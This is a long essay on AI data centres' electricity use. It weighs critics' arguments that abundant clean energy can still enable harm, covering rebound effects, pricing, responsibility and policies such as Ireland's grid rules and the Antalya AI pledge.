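The physicist Amory Lovins gave this warning in late 1977, in Mother Earth News' *The Plowboy Interview*. He was the British representative of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and had become famous the year before for an essay on American energy policy. It contrasted a "hard path" of ever more reactors, coal mines and large power stations with a "soft path" of efficiency, renewable sources and equipment that ordinary people could control.

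When the interviewer asked about fusion, Lovins said he opposed it because it would leave radioactive waste, produce neutrons that could make bomb material, and add another complicated, centralised way to generate electricity. In an aside about the waste, he made his famous remark that even if fusion turned out to be clean, people would lack the discipline to use it with restraint, and discovering such a source would be "little short of disastrous". He wanted energy "adequate for our needs", without an excess "with which we could do mischief to the earth or to each other".

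In the interview where he made the remark, Lovins also praised wind turbines and solar heating. He objected to concentrated power beyond what people needed, not to energy itself, and he thought the United States already had about twice as much electricity as it could use to advantage. Cheap solar panels have since blurred his distinction, because a solar farm that feeds a 1 GW cluster is renewable but is neither small nor controlled by the people who use the AI.

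In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) warns that AI's electricity demand is so uncertain that companies could overbuild by more than $100 billion, and he wants the investors who hope to profit to carry that risk. Lovins and Locke (*AI*, March 2026) call renewables "by far the cheaper, faster choice" for powering data centres.

In the *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1975), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich assumed for the sake of argument that engineers had removed every hazard of nuclear power and that the world had all the cheap, clean electricity it wanted. He wrote that the result might be the end of civilisation.

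He reasoned that people depend on ecosystems for fertile soil, fish, and control of floods and pests, and that almost everything people do with energy damages those systems a little. He granted that clean power would cut carbon dioxide and oil pollution, but he expected people to use it to mine poorer ores, farm marginal land, build over estuaries and make more synthetic poisons. He compared giving society such power "at this point" to "giving an idiot child a machine gun".

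In an objection printed above Ehrlich's essay, the newsletter's editors noted that his reasoning would count equally against cheap solar power, and asked whether it would condemn poor countries to too little energy for a decent life. The essay recommends better farming methods for those countries but does not say how much energy their people should have.

### The reactions to cold fusion

In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. The following month, the Los Angeles Times article *Fear of Fusion* collected reactions from people who worried that it might work. In it Ehrlich repeated his comparison with the machine gun, and people usually quote this version. They seldom add that, according to the same article, he had "no problem" with cheap, clean, inexhaustible power in itself and thought it could be a tremendous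 boon. He objected that industrial societies had not used power wisely so far. He also doubted that fusion would arrive in time to help, or that a single invention could solve problems that were mostly social and political.

Jeremy Rifkin, an author and activist, called fusion "the worst thing that could happen to our planet", arguing that unlimited power would let people use up everything else. The article includes no concession from him like Ehrlich's. He also cited a study forecasting that 88% of the world's oil and gas reserves would be gone by 2025. Known reserves are now larger than they were in 1989.

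The article's most useful example, which comes from its reporter rather than the critics, is a hydrogen-powered bulldozer that emits no pollution but can still knock down trees or clear farmland for houses. Changing the fuel eliminates the harm from exhaust but not the harm from how the machine is used.

Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), discussed the announcement in a newspaper column. Meadows (1989) starts with the attractions: no smog or acid rain, and energy that poor countries could afford and that no "scientific priesthood" would need to run. She then turns to enthusiasts' plans to grind up ordinary rock for its copper, leaving more than 99% of the rock in heaps, and to make fertiliser for every farmer, although fertiliser washes into rivers. She argues that if people's material desires stayed unlimited, they would reach environmental limits sooner.

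She also took the scramble over the discovery as evidence of how people would behave. The university had applied for five patents, more than 200 companies had asked about buying in, and Congress was interested in the military advantage. She hoped cold fusion was a mirage, and it was. She preferred sunlight partly because it arrives "at a regulated pace that can't be hustled" and is hard for anybody to corner. That is less true now, because a rich company can cover a great many square metres with solar panels, even though each one still receives the same energy.

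### The argument and its premises

Together these remarks suggest an argument with four premises.

1. Nearly every activity, good or bad, needs energy.

2. Cheaper energy leads people to do more of all of them.

3. Nothing about the energy steers it towards the good activities.

4. The extra harm exceeds the extra good.

The conclusion is that clean, cheap and abundant energy would make the world worse, at least while people behave as they do now. The bulldozer example alone supports a more modest conclusion, that using energy can be harmful even when its source is clean. This is enough to refute the sourcing argument's claim that all the serious harm comes from generation.

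The premise about cheaper energy is true, but the effect can be small. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to a price with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For small changes,

rise in an activity ≈ fall in energy price × energy's share of the cost × elasticity

Suppose clearing a hectare of forest costs $2,000, of which $200 is fuel. If fuel became free and each 1% fall in cost led people to clear 1% more forest, they would clear about 10% more. That would be a real loss, but the other $1,800 of cost, the value of the standing trees, and the law do most to protect forests. Cheap energy matters far more where energy is most of the cost, as it would be in extracting metal from common rock, the kind of case Ehrlich and Meadows chose.

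People mostly buy what helps them, so their spending steers energy towards uses that benefit somebody. This steering fails when the harm falls on wildlife or on people who are not party to the purchase.

The half-century since Ehrlich's essay gives a rough test of whether the extra harm exceeds the extra good. The world now uses about two and a half times as much energy. Its population has doubled, and life expectancy has risen from about 60 years to 73. Rifkin said in 1989 that 800 million people went to bed hungry. The United Nations estimate for 2024 was about 670 million, in a world with 3 billion more people. But the share of fish stocks that are overfished has grown from about a tenth to more than a third, and the wildlife populations in WWF's index shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2020. Ehrlich was right about much of the damage, although the collapse he predicted has not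 happened.

The total depends on how much weight someone gives to animals and wild places. The test is also imperfect, because most of the extra energy came from fossil fuels and was often expensive. Even if most uses of cheap power are good, the overall effect can be harmful. If cheap power made 100 new projects possible, and 99 of them did $1 million of good each while the last did $100 million of harm, the world would lose $1 million overall.

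Another reply is that the argument would condemn any general-purpose good. Literacy helps both nurses and forgers, and roads carry both ambulances and burglars, yet nobody wants less of either for that reason. Ehrlich has a partial answer, because he treats energy use as a measure of how much material people dig up, move and transform, and teaching a child to read involves little of that. Explosives may be a closer comparison, but governments restrict them by controlling who can buy them and for what purpose, not by keeping the price high for every buyer.

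Scarcity is a poor way to restrain energy use because it rations by ability to pay. When electricity is expensive, a poor family turns off its heating long before a rich one stops heating its swimming pool. Shue had this worry about cutting emissions wherever that was cheapest. It also applies to the hope that expensive electricity will discourage frivolous or harmful uses, since people running a profitable fraud can afford the electricity.

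### Whether rules can keep up

The critics could accept that rules and self-restraint are better than scarcity, but their best answer is that the energy would arrive before either. Ehrlich qualified his objection with "at this point", and Meadows hoped that people would have more time to learn to live within limits.

Ehrlich named the destruction of the ozone layer as one way civilisation might end. Chemists had warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were causing it, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases without limiting energy use. Rules on carbon dioxide, by contrast, have lagged badly. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about two-thirds. The ozone problem was easier to solve because a few companies made the gases and could sell substitutes.

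Rules for AI could plausibly lag far behind its growth. Inglesant (2026) warns in *The AI surge* that the rush to innovate may overtake responsible development, while companies put most of their spending into data centres. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI law into an act, and a developer can build a data centre in less time. But the critics' answer justifies holding back power only if governments would use the delay to write rules, and they might not.

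### The rebound effect

The warning that people will use whatever energy they get resembles a more precise idea in economics, the rebound effect. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made coal worth burning for more purposes. A rebound is a rise in use that cancels part of the saving from greater efficiency. When the rise cancels more than the whole saving, economists call it Jevons's paradox, or backfire.

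Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply the idea of rebound effects to AI. They call a rebound direct when a cheaper product leads people to use more of it, indirect when people spend the savings on something else, and economy-wide when it changes what whole industries produce. Their main evidence of a direct rebound is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though its chips had become more efficient. They conclude that efficiency alone cannot be relied on to shrink AI's footprint. The chip figures fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because AI models were also becoming more useful, which would have raised demand even at a constant price.

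To see when a rebound becomes a backfire, suppose better chips and software halve both the cost of an AI task and the electricity it uses.

| Elasticity of demand | Number of tasks | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

Total electricity use rises only if the elasticity exceeds 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing, and most fall below that. A study of Amazon's early cloud service found 1.2 in 2013, but of the more recent studies of rented computing, one found about 0.5 and another found 0.63 to 0.94. None measured demand for AI computing itself.

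Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to language models by the token, a short piece of text. Several companies often host the same openly available model at different prices, so the team could compare prices without differences in model quality affecting the results. When a host's price was 1% lower, its customers bought about 1.1% more tokens.

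That figure overstates the response of the whole market, since much of the extra business came from other hosts and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons's paradox is unlikely. They leave open whether one could occur in the long run, because companies may take years to reorganise their work around cheaper AI.

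A price cut in 2026 shows the same mixture of growth and switching. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, a post by the marketplace OpenRouter, reports that after OpenAI discounted two of its GPT 5.6 models there, daily use of one rose 5.6-fold and of the other 13.8-fold. Their combined share of all tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8% while competitors' share shrank, so the multiples are a poor guide to total AI use.

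Over longer periods, spending has risen while prices have fallen. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023 and that spending on language models doubled in about half a year. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this "Jevons paradox in action". But the two figures cover different periods, and neither measures electricity use. Users also moved to better models, which can do work that older ones could not do at any price.

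Ordinary data centres are a more reassuring precedent. Rottenberg and colleagues report that their workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20% to 70%, so energy per unit of work fell by 61% to 73%. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that this is unlikely to happen again, because demand for older kinds of computing was finite, whereas models that reason at length can use more computing on almost any problem. That is plausible, although nobody has measured where demand would level off. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds AI to a model of the world's energy system and has to assume a range of values for the elasticity.

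Cheaper power would increase AI use much less than cheaper computing would, because electricity is a small part of what a cluster costs. Suppose a 1 GW cluster costs $40 billion and lasts five years, which is $8 billion a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $530 million a year, or 6% of the total. If the price of power halved, AI would become about 3% cheaper, and with an elasticity of 1.1 people would use a little over 3% more of it. Similarly, a chip that did the same work for the same price with half the electricity would make AI only 3% cheaper, so electricity use would fall by nearly half.

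The availability of power matters much more. An operator whose grid connection is full cannot install more chips, whatever it would pay, and if new chips need half the electricity, it will probably install twice as many. A new supply of clean power can also determine whether a company builds a large system at all, as in Gui and Dai's model. Bill McKibben, a writer and climate campaigner, says the despairing question he hears most often is what use clean energy is if AI data centres will consume it all. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, he answers with an example from Lovins. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, but actual use came nowhere near that.

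### Harmful work on clean power

A cluster's power source and the value of its work can vary independently. In an article for Common Dreams, McKibben complains both that xAI's Memphis cluster runs on polluting gas turbines and that the AI it supports goes on "long happy rants about Hitler". Switching to solar power would address only the first complaint.

A cluster running on clean power can still increase carbon dioxide emissions if its AI is used to extract more oil. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft supplied AI to help ExxonMobil increase production in Texas and New Mexico by 50,000 barrels a day. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that the resulting emissions could be several times as large as the company's targets for removing carbon from the air. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra oil would release nearly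 8 million tonnes a year, compared with 4.3 million for a 1 GW cluster running entirely on gas.

Some of that oil would replace oil from other producers, so the net increase in emissions might be only half as large. It would still be comparable to the emissions of the gas-fired cluster, even if the computers doing the work ran on wind power. Luccioni and colleagues note that Microsoft's accounts did not include these emissions because company reports don't cover what customers do with the product.

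Most disputed uses are less clear. Luccioni and colleagues point to targeted advertising, which earns technology companies enormous sums and leads people to buy things they otherwise wouldn't. One could reply that adverts pay for free search and maps, and that better navigation reduces fuel use. *The Problem of Data Centers*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the cost of the build-out makes the problem worse, because investors who want a return push AI companies towards "increasingly toxic business models". If so, the size of a cluster can influence what its operator uses it for, since a bigger investment has to earn more.

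Daniel Castro, a technology policy analyst whose view Luccioni and colleagues discuss, sees no reason to treat AI's energy use differently from the energy people use to watch television or microwave popcorn. Luccioni and colleagues answer that AI has many uses, and that governments can favour some over others. Garland and Heneghan, who take a middle position, expect AI's electricity demand to grow more than tenfold by 2030 in their scenarios, but say the aim should be more useful output per unit of energy rather than the least possible AI. That is a sensible aim, but people would still disagree about what counts as useful.

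### Limiting power to slow AI

Some people would limit AI's electricity to slow it as a whole, rather than argue over each use. Power lines are hard to hide, and officials would not have to judge which requests are worthwhile. A limit could also give rules time to catch up. Power shortages do slow construction. Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026) reports that shortages of power and other constraints are delaying even more projects than moratoriums are, and The Week's *Data centers* (2026) suggests that growth may soon hit a bottleneck.

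Deliberate limits have achieved less. More than 300 local bans in the United States have delayed only three projects, with a total demand of 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is equivalent to 6% of the 38 GW developers expect to bring online in 2027. A developer blocked in one county can often build in the next. National limits are harder to avoid, but when China drove out its bitcoin miners in 2021, many moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. AI companies could also move abroad if their governments let them export the chips.

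A limit on data centres still serves a purpose if the operator moves elsewhere. Residents who don't want a data centre avoid having one, and the move delays the operator. But the limit can harm the climate if the new site has a dirtier grid, or if an operator that cannot get a grid connection burns gas on site.

Whether a limit on power is fair depends on who goes without when power is short. If the example cluster earns just enough to cover its $8.5 billion of yearly costs, it brings in about 97 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses. Its operator would rather pay sixteen times the normal price than leave the chips idle. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of metal that sells for around $3, so it could not pay more than about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour even if it had no other costs. In an open market for scarce power, the smelter would close long before the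 cluster. A limit therefore slows AI only if it applies specifically to data centres.

Even under a fixed limit on power, each operator would decide which work to drop and would probably keep whatever earned most, so advertising would survive more easily than a university's research into crop diseases. A limit fixed in watts would also allow far more AI work each year as the energy needed for each task falls. Supporters can answer that the limit still holds back whoever would otherwise have grown fastest, which is its purpose if the danger lies in the scale of AI rather than in particular uses.

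A tax on AI use would avoid pushing operators towards gas. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes one, mainly because of unemployment and inequality. The paper addresses the objection that a tax would stop cheap AI from spreading widely and benefiting everybody. It argues that governments could start the tax only once AI was transforming the economy, and that the economic risks outweigh the benefit of lower prices. But a tax on each token, like a limit on power, treats a cancer researcher and a spammer the same way.

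### Who is responsible for the use

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution argue for holding companies accountable instead. That requires deciding which company, and the oil example has at least three candidates: the wind farm that supplies the power, the operator that runs the cluster and the oil company that uses the results.

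The oil company has the clearest responsibility because it decides to pump the oil and profits from selling it. This does not excuse the others. One party's responsibility does not shrink when another's grows, as Parfit's example of the two shooters shows. Each party's responsibility depends on what it knew and what it could have prevented.

The operator of a wind farm that sells to the grid cannot tell who uses its power or withhold it from a particular customer. American utilities know who their customers are, but they generally have to serve everyone in their area on the same terms. This rule makes sense, because a utility that could cut off any business it disapproved of would have more control over people's lives than most of us would want.

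Operators know more about harmful uses and can do more to stop them, though this varies by operator. An operator that runs its own models sets the rules for using them, can detect many kinds of abuse and can close accounts. When the model itself produces harmful output, such as praise of Hitler, the operator also trained it. An operator that only rents out chips may see little beyond how much power and data its customers use. Microsoft was in the stronger position to know and act in its ExxonMobil deal, because the purpose of the contract was to find more oil. Luccioni and colleagues hold the AI industry responsible for knowing the effects of its products, and want companies to disclose when they sell AI for oil and gas exploration.

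Users are responsible for what they intend and for what they could easily foresee. An operator's weak safeguards do not excuse someone who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners. But a shopper who sees a targeted advert did not choose the system that selected it, so responsibility lies with the advertiser and the company that sold the space.

The hardest case among suppliers is a developer that builds a solar farm for one cluster. Unlike a plant that sells to the grid, the developer knows its customer and can refuse before signing. But the contract may last fifteen years, and the models on the cluster will change many times, so the developer can't foresee most of what they will do. If the customer's main business is already harmful at signing, though, the developer can't claim it didn't know.

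## What can be asked of operators, governments and users

Someone who accepts the whole sourcing argument would ask an operator only for clean power. People who reject one of its premises may also want it to build a smaller cluster, cut back when the grid is short of power, pay for new power lines, or put its computers to better use. Governments, companies and campaigners have turned most of these demands into rules, promises or proposals.

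### Clean power

Türkiye launched the voluntary *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* at the COP31 climate talks, which it hosted in November 2026. Signatories agree to run more of their AI infrastructure on zero- and low-emission energy, support better reporting of AI's environmental effects, and help developing countries use AI against climate change. Governments can also tick a box to show interest in "progressively" requiring clean power for AI infrastructure.

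The pledge fits the premise that operators can choose clean power and that their choice matters, but it creates no obligations. Its main text sets no figure or deadline for clean power and no test of additionality, so a signatory could count unbundled certificates. The ITU, the United Nations agency that launched the pledge with Türkiye, promises that yearly reviews until 2030 will ensure accountability (ITU 2026). But the text only invites signatories to take stock of their collective progress, so no company has to account for its own. Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, makes this objection in WRI's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), though he thinks the pledge points in the right direction.

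Few large operators have signed the pledge. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) counts 90 endorsements at the launch, including nine countries and one big technology company, China's Alibaba. Türkiye's industry minister counted 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but mentioned its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. That target fits the strong version of the sourcing argument, which holds that the amount of electricity used doesn't matter. If Amazon met the target but tripled its electricity use from 2019, its emissions from electricity would be 5% higher than in that year.

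Ireland has gone much further. Its energy regulator had in effect stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid around Dublin, but in December 2025 it began allowing connections again, on conditions explained in Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a law firm's guide. Within six years of opening, a data centre that draws 1 megawatt or more must match at least 80% of its yearly consumption with additional renewable power generated in Ireland. One that draws 10 megawatts or more must also provide a nearby power plant or battery that can cover its whole demand, and cannot start up until that is ready. The grid company EirGrid decides when the plant runs. EirGrid can also shrink or end the connection of a data centre that misses the 80% requirement, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP*, another law firm's guide.

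The Irish rule is meant to make the premise about choice true by law. It requires additionality and delivery, but not hourly matching. Whether it works depends on what limits construction. A 100-megawatt data centre uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, and matching 80% of that would take about 270 megawatts of wind turbines averaging 30% of their maximum output. Ireland added only 800 megawatts of wind and solar in 2025 and needs 2,000 a year to meet its 2030 target, according to the Climate Change Advisory Council's *Annual Review 2026* (2026). Three such data centres would need about as much new capacity as the whole country added that year. EirGrid counts a wind farm as additional if it is new and unsubsidised. But if slow planning and weak power lines limit construction, a wind farm that serves a data centre may take a permit or grid connection that another would have used, in which case the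 data centre would meet the rule without adding any clean power.

Three environmental groups have gone to court over the rule, arguing in ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) that it would lock Ireland into expensive, high-emitting gas for years. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ points out that the other 20% of the power can come from gas or diesel. For the 100-megawatt data centre, that would mean about 70,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The six-year allowance could matter more, because a data centre that ran entirely on gas until the deadline would emit 2.1 million tonnes, as much as the 20% would add in thirty years.

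The High Court began hearing the case in November 2026 (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The regulator's lawyers replied that its main job is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026), a concern the sourcing argument leaves out. Meanwhile, EirGrid is applying the rule, and companies that seek a connection do so at their own risk.

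New York passed a narrower law in 2022. For two years, the state could not issue new air permits to fossil-fuel plants that powered cryptocurrency mining on site, or renew permits if the mining would use more electricity. The law followed a dispute over a former coal plant on Seneca Lake, whose owner had converted it to gas and was using it to mine bitcoin. The moratorium ended in November 2024. It did not apply to miners who bought power from the grid, though they could cause just as much carbon dioxide to be emitted where gas plants meet any extra demand.

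### Less power

Asking for lower energy use makes sense to anyone who doubts that operators can get enough clean power or thinks emissions aren't the only serious harm. On the weak reading of the sourcing argument, it is also reasonable wherever the power is dirty.

Efficiency standards are the mildest form of regulation. Power usage effectiveness is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a figure of 1.5 means that cooling and other overheads add 50%. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as enacted in 2023, requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach 1.2.

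Suppose a cluster has a 1 GW grid connection. At a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total facility power divided by computing power) of 1.5, its computers get 667 MW, and at 1.2 they get 833 MW. An operator that can buy more chips will use the extra power to run them, so a standard requiring the lower PUE will give it 25% more computing and save no electricity. Such a standard also ignores how much work the chips do with the power they get. European law already makes larger data centres report on their energy use, which would help regulators write better standards.

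A moratorium is the strictest request. In Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), a European campaign calls for an immediate stop to large data centres in Europe and announces protests in many countries for 6 and 7 November 2026. The campaign is worried about how much power data centres use as well as how they get it, because it thinks the world needs to consume less energy. It therefore rejects the conclusion of the sourcing argument, not just one of the supporting claims. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. The bill has not become law.

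Grid companies have imposed pauses of their own for practical reasons. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review by engineers at Aalborg University, reports that the grid operators of Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands had stopped accepting new applications for connections. Amsterdam did so because its grid had too little capacity for large new customers.

A blanket moratorium stops the cleanest cluster along with the dirtiest. It also gives operators no reason to offer anything better, since no offer will get them a connection. Ireland's experience suggests that a pause may be most useful as a threat, because the regulator could insist on new wind farms only while it could refuse connections.

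### When and where clusters draw power

Some people ask clusters to use less electricity for a few hours when demand peaks, partly to relieve the grid. They therefore don't accept that all the serious harms come from how power stations generate electricity.

The cuts could be small. In an analysis that Song and colleagues cite, large customers could make room for 76 GW of new American demand by giving up 0.25% of their electricity, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. If a 1 GW cluster has to earn about 97 cents per kilowatt-hour, as in the earlier example, the lost work would cost about $21 million a year, against total costs of $8.5 billion.

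Some rules now require or reward such cuts. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. In January 2026, PJM announced a scheme called "Connect and Manage". It lets large customers that don't bring their own power plant connect before the grid has the upgrades they need, if they accept that PJM may limit their supply.

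Operators often respond to such limits by starting their diesel generators. This relieves the grid but exposes neighbours to more nitrogen oxides and soot, perhaps on a hot, still day when the air is already polluted. A rule that gave credit only for batteries or cuts in computing would avoid this.

Governments can also ask operators to build in better places. About 97% of Ireland's data centres are in Dublin, and in January 2026 the government published a plan to put very large electricity users near renewable plants, sometimes in "green energy parks". The best argument for this is that Ireland wastes some wind power because its power lines cannot carry it all to the cities. A cluster on the windy side of a full line can use electricity that would otherwise be wasted. This is a much stronger reason to choose a site than a low average carbon intensity.

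Operators mostly choose places that can connect them quickly. In the review by Song and colleagues, connecting a new data centre takes about ten years in Amsterdam or Tokyo, two and a half in Dallas and two in Mumbai, where the grid runs mostly on coal. Even a sensible move away from a crowded grid can fail. An American company chose County Mayo, in the west of Ireland, because power is short around Dublin, but its data centre lost its planning permission over climate concerns (The Irish Times, *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned*, 2026).

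### Paying for the grid

Operators also face demands to pay for costs they cause beyond emissions. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to build or buy the generation their data centres need, and to pay for grid upgrades even if they use less power than planned. The pledge isn't legally binding.

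Payment can make up for higher bills more fully than for most other harms. A household that has lost $100 gets all of it back if the operator covers the cost, but no payment can cure a child's asthma.

Working out who caused which cost is difficult. A promise to pay only for lines and transformers leaves other customers paying higher power prices, such as those in PJM's auctions.

Binding rules vary in how much of the grid's costs they recover from new customers. In Britain, a new customer on a local network pays only the part of the cost of strengthening it that exceeds £1,720 per kilovolt-ampere, according to Song and colleagues. If a 20-megavolt-ampere data centre required £40 million of work, it would pay £5.6 million and other customers would pay the rest. The Ohio utility whose waiting list shrank by more than half is stricter. New data centres there must pay for at least 85% of the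 power they reserve, for up to twelve years, whether they use it or not. This protects other customers if a cluster closes early or never opens.

### What the computing is for

People who judge a cluster by what it does reject the sourcing argument's conclusion, because they think two operators with equally clean power can deserve opposite judgments. Rules that tie electricity to the purpose of computing are rare, and the clearest ones concern cryptocurrency. New York's moratorium was one of them, because it would not have applied to a gas plant that supplied an AI cluster. British Columbia announced in October 2025 that it would permanently refuse new grid connections to cryptocurrency miners. It also decided to make AI companies compete for 300 megawatts of power every two years.

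The Netherlands comes closest to a general rule. Since January 2026 it has ordered its queue for grid connections by social importance, so housing, hospitals, schools and national defence come before other projects, as Song and colleagues describe. But the queue ranks customers, not the computing they do. A hospital gets priority for its whole building, including non-essential uses such as televisions, while a commercial data centre that analyses the hospital's scans would presumably have to wait.

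Cryptocurrency mining is easy to single out because the machines that mine bitcoin can do nothing else, whereas an AI cluster may be used to design drugs and write adverts on the same day. In her submission on the Mayo data centre, the novelist Sally Rooney argued that much of what data centres do is advertising, which she called "pointless". Many people would agree, but to act on this, a planning authority would need to know which customers a data centre will have in ten years.

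Officials have an easier job when they know in advance what the computers will be used for. A government can refuse to rent computers for a use it forbids, and can attach conditions when it gives an AI company land, tax relief or public money. Otherwise, rules about use work better when they apply to the AI company or its customers than when they apply to electricity consumption.

### Whether a community had a say

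A broader set of demands comes from the environmental justice movement, which began with residents protesting against pollution in their neighbourhoods. *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) uses the movement's distinction between three kinds of justice to discuss when it is permissible to develop an AI system.

Distributive justice concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Van Uffelen and Lauwaert, with Mark Coeckelbergh and Olya Kudina, propose that an AI system's benefits should outweigh its environmental impact, that it should do as much as possible for the worst off, and that it should leave nobody below a minimum level of well-being. In their example, AI that balances electricity grids helps countries such as the Netherlands and Belgium use more wind and solar power, while its own emissions add to warming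 that does the most damage in poorer countries. Adding up the gains and losses would not show how unevenly they are distributed.

Procedural justice concerns who decides. The proposal would give everyone affected by a decision a voice, and the most affected groups significant weight, perhaps enough to determine the outcome. Future generations and animals would need someone to speak for them.

Justice as recognition concerns whether institutions treat people as equals. Van Uffelen and colleagues illustrate it with countries that offer same-sex couples a legal equivalent of marriage but not marriage itself. This ranks their relationships lower even if they have all the same rights.

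The paper responds to the objection that renewable power would make all this unnecessary. It argues that harms such as water use, mining and waste would remain, and that a data centre may take wind power that local people would have used. Neither point depends on a special sense of justice, since an ordinary list of harms could include both.

Some distinctive objections to AI clusters concern procedure and recognition. Suppose a county council negotiates in secret with a company it has agreed not to name, then approves a cluster. The operator builds a new wind farm to power it, keeps the fans quiet and pays for every new line, but residents learn of the project only when construction begins. They can accept that the cluster does them no harm and still object that a company and a few officials decided what their town will look like for decades without asking them, and that the secrecy implies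 their views were not worth hearing. A better power source cannot answer either objection.

Clean power strengthens the neighbours' claim in one respect, by making them a much larger share of the people a cluster affects. The people a coal-powered cluster harms most may live in hot, poor countries thousands of miles away, and it would be odd to let one American county speak for them. Running the cluster on new wind power removes most of that climate damage.

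The criteria are hard to apply as they stand. Very few products do as much as possible for the worst-off people in the world, so read strictly, the criteria would rule out most software, including software that doesn't use AI. Giving neighbours a decisive vote could also push clusters out of rich towns, which can afford lawyers, and into poor towns that need the tax revenue. Van Uffelen and colleagues concede that the criteria are vague and offer them as a starting point for debate. The requirement to hear people before deciding is the easiest to adopt, because people don't first have to agree on how to weigh the benefits of a chatbot against harm to a river.

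Ireland already does some of this. A data centre there can accept a grid connection only once it has full planning permission and the time for legal challenges has run out, so objectors get a hearing first. The Antalya pledge contains no such commitment, and WRI criticises it for that. People who have no early say may later oppose a project through whatever they control, such as its water supply. Song and colleagues report that Detroit's city council passed a resolution in 2026 against unrestricted water use by data centres, and that a nearby utility authority suspended one data centre's water supply for twelve months.

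### What individual users owe

Ordinary users can fairly say that their own consumption is negligible. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty short questions a day, at about 0.3 watt-hours each, uses 2.2 kilowatt-hours a year. At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that produces 0.9 kilograms, about as much as driving a petrol car five kilometres. Users who feel guilty about this would cut their emissions far more by skipping one short car journey a month.

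The argument that one person's AI use takes little energy does not cover every kind of use. Ten long tasks a day, each using a thousand times the energy of an ordinary query, would take about 1,100 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly a third of what a typical European household uses. That is a good reason for people to stop running AI agents on work they will never read.

Another reply to the defence is that users share responsibility for what the industry builds. Operators build clusters because they expect people to use and pay for AI, so counting only the electricity for each question leaves out model training and the rest of the build-out. One can instead estimate a user's share from what they pay. If a cluster earns about 97 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses, a subscription of $20 a month pays for roughly 250 kilowatt-hours a year, more than a hundred times what the twenty daily questions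 consume directly. On gas power, that emits about 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which does $19 of damage at the EPA's estimate. The figure is rough because part of the subscription pays salaries and investors add their own money.

The $19 a year is a subscriber's share of the total, and the difference one subscriber makes may be smaller. Companies are building far ahead of current sales, so a cancelled subscription may change little for now. Over many customers and several years, though, revenue does affect how much they build, and making only a small contribution is no excuse, for the reasons Parfit gave. So the reply is right that paying users bear some responsibility, but it is modest and much less than the operator's, because the operator chooses the power supply and users usually cannot find out which data centre handled their question.

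It would be unreasonable, then, to ask most people to give up AI on climate grounds, but it is reasonable to ask them not to use it to harm others, to avoid wasteful use of the most energy-intensive features, and to prefer an operator with cleaner power when they can tell the difference. Large customers, such as universities and ministries, can do more by writing requirements for clean power and disclosure into their contracts. The Antalya pledge covers organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it.

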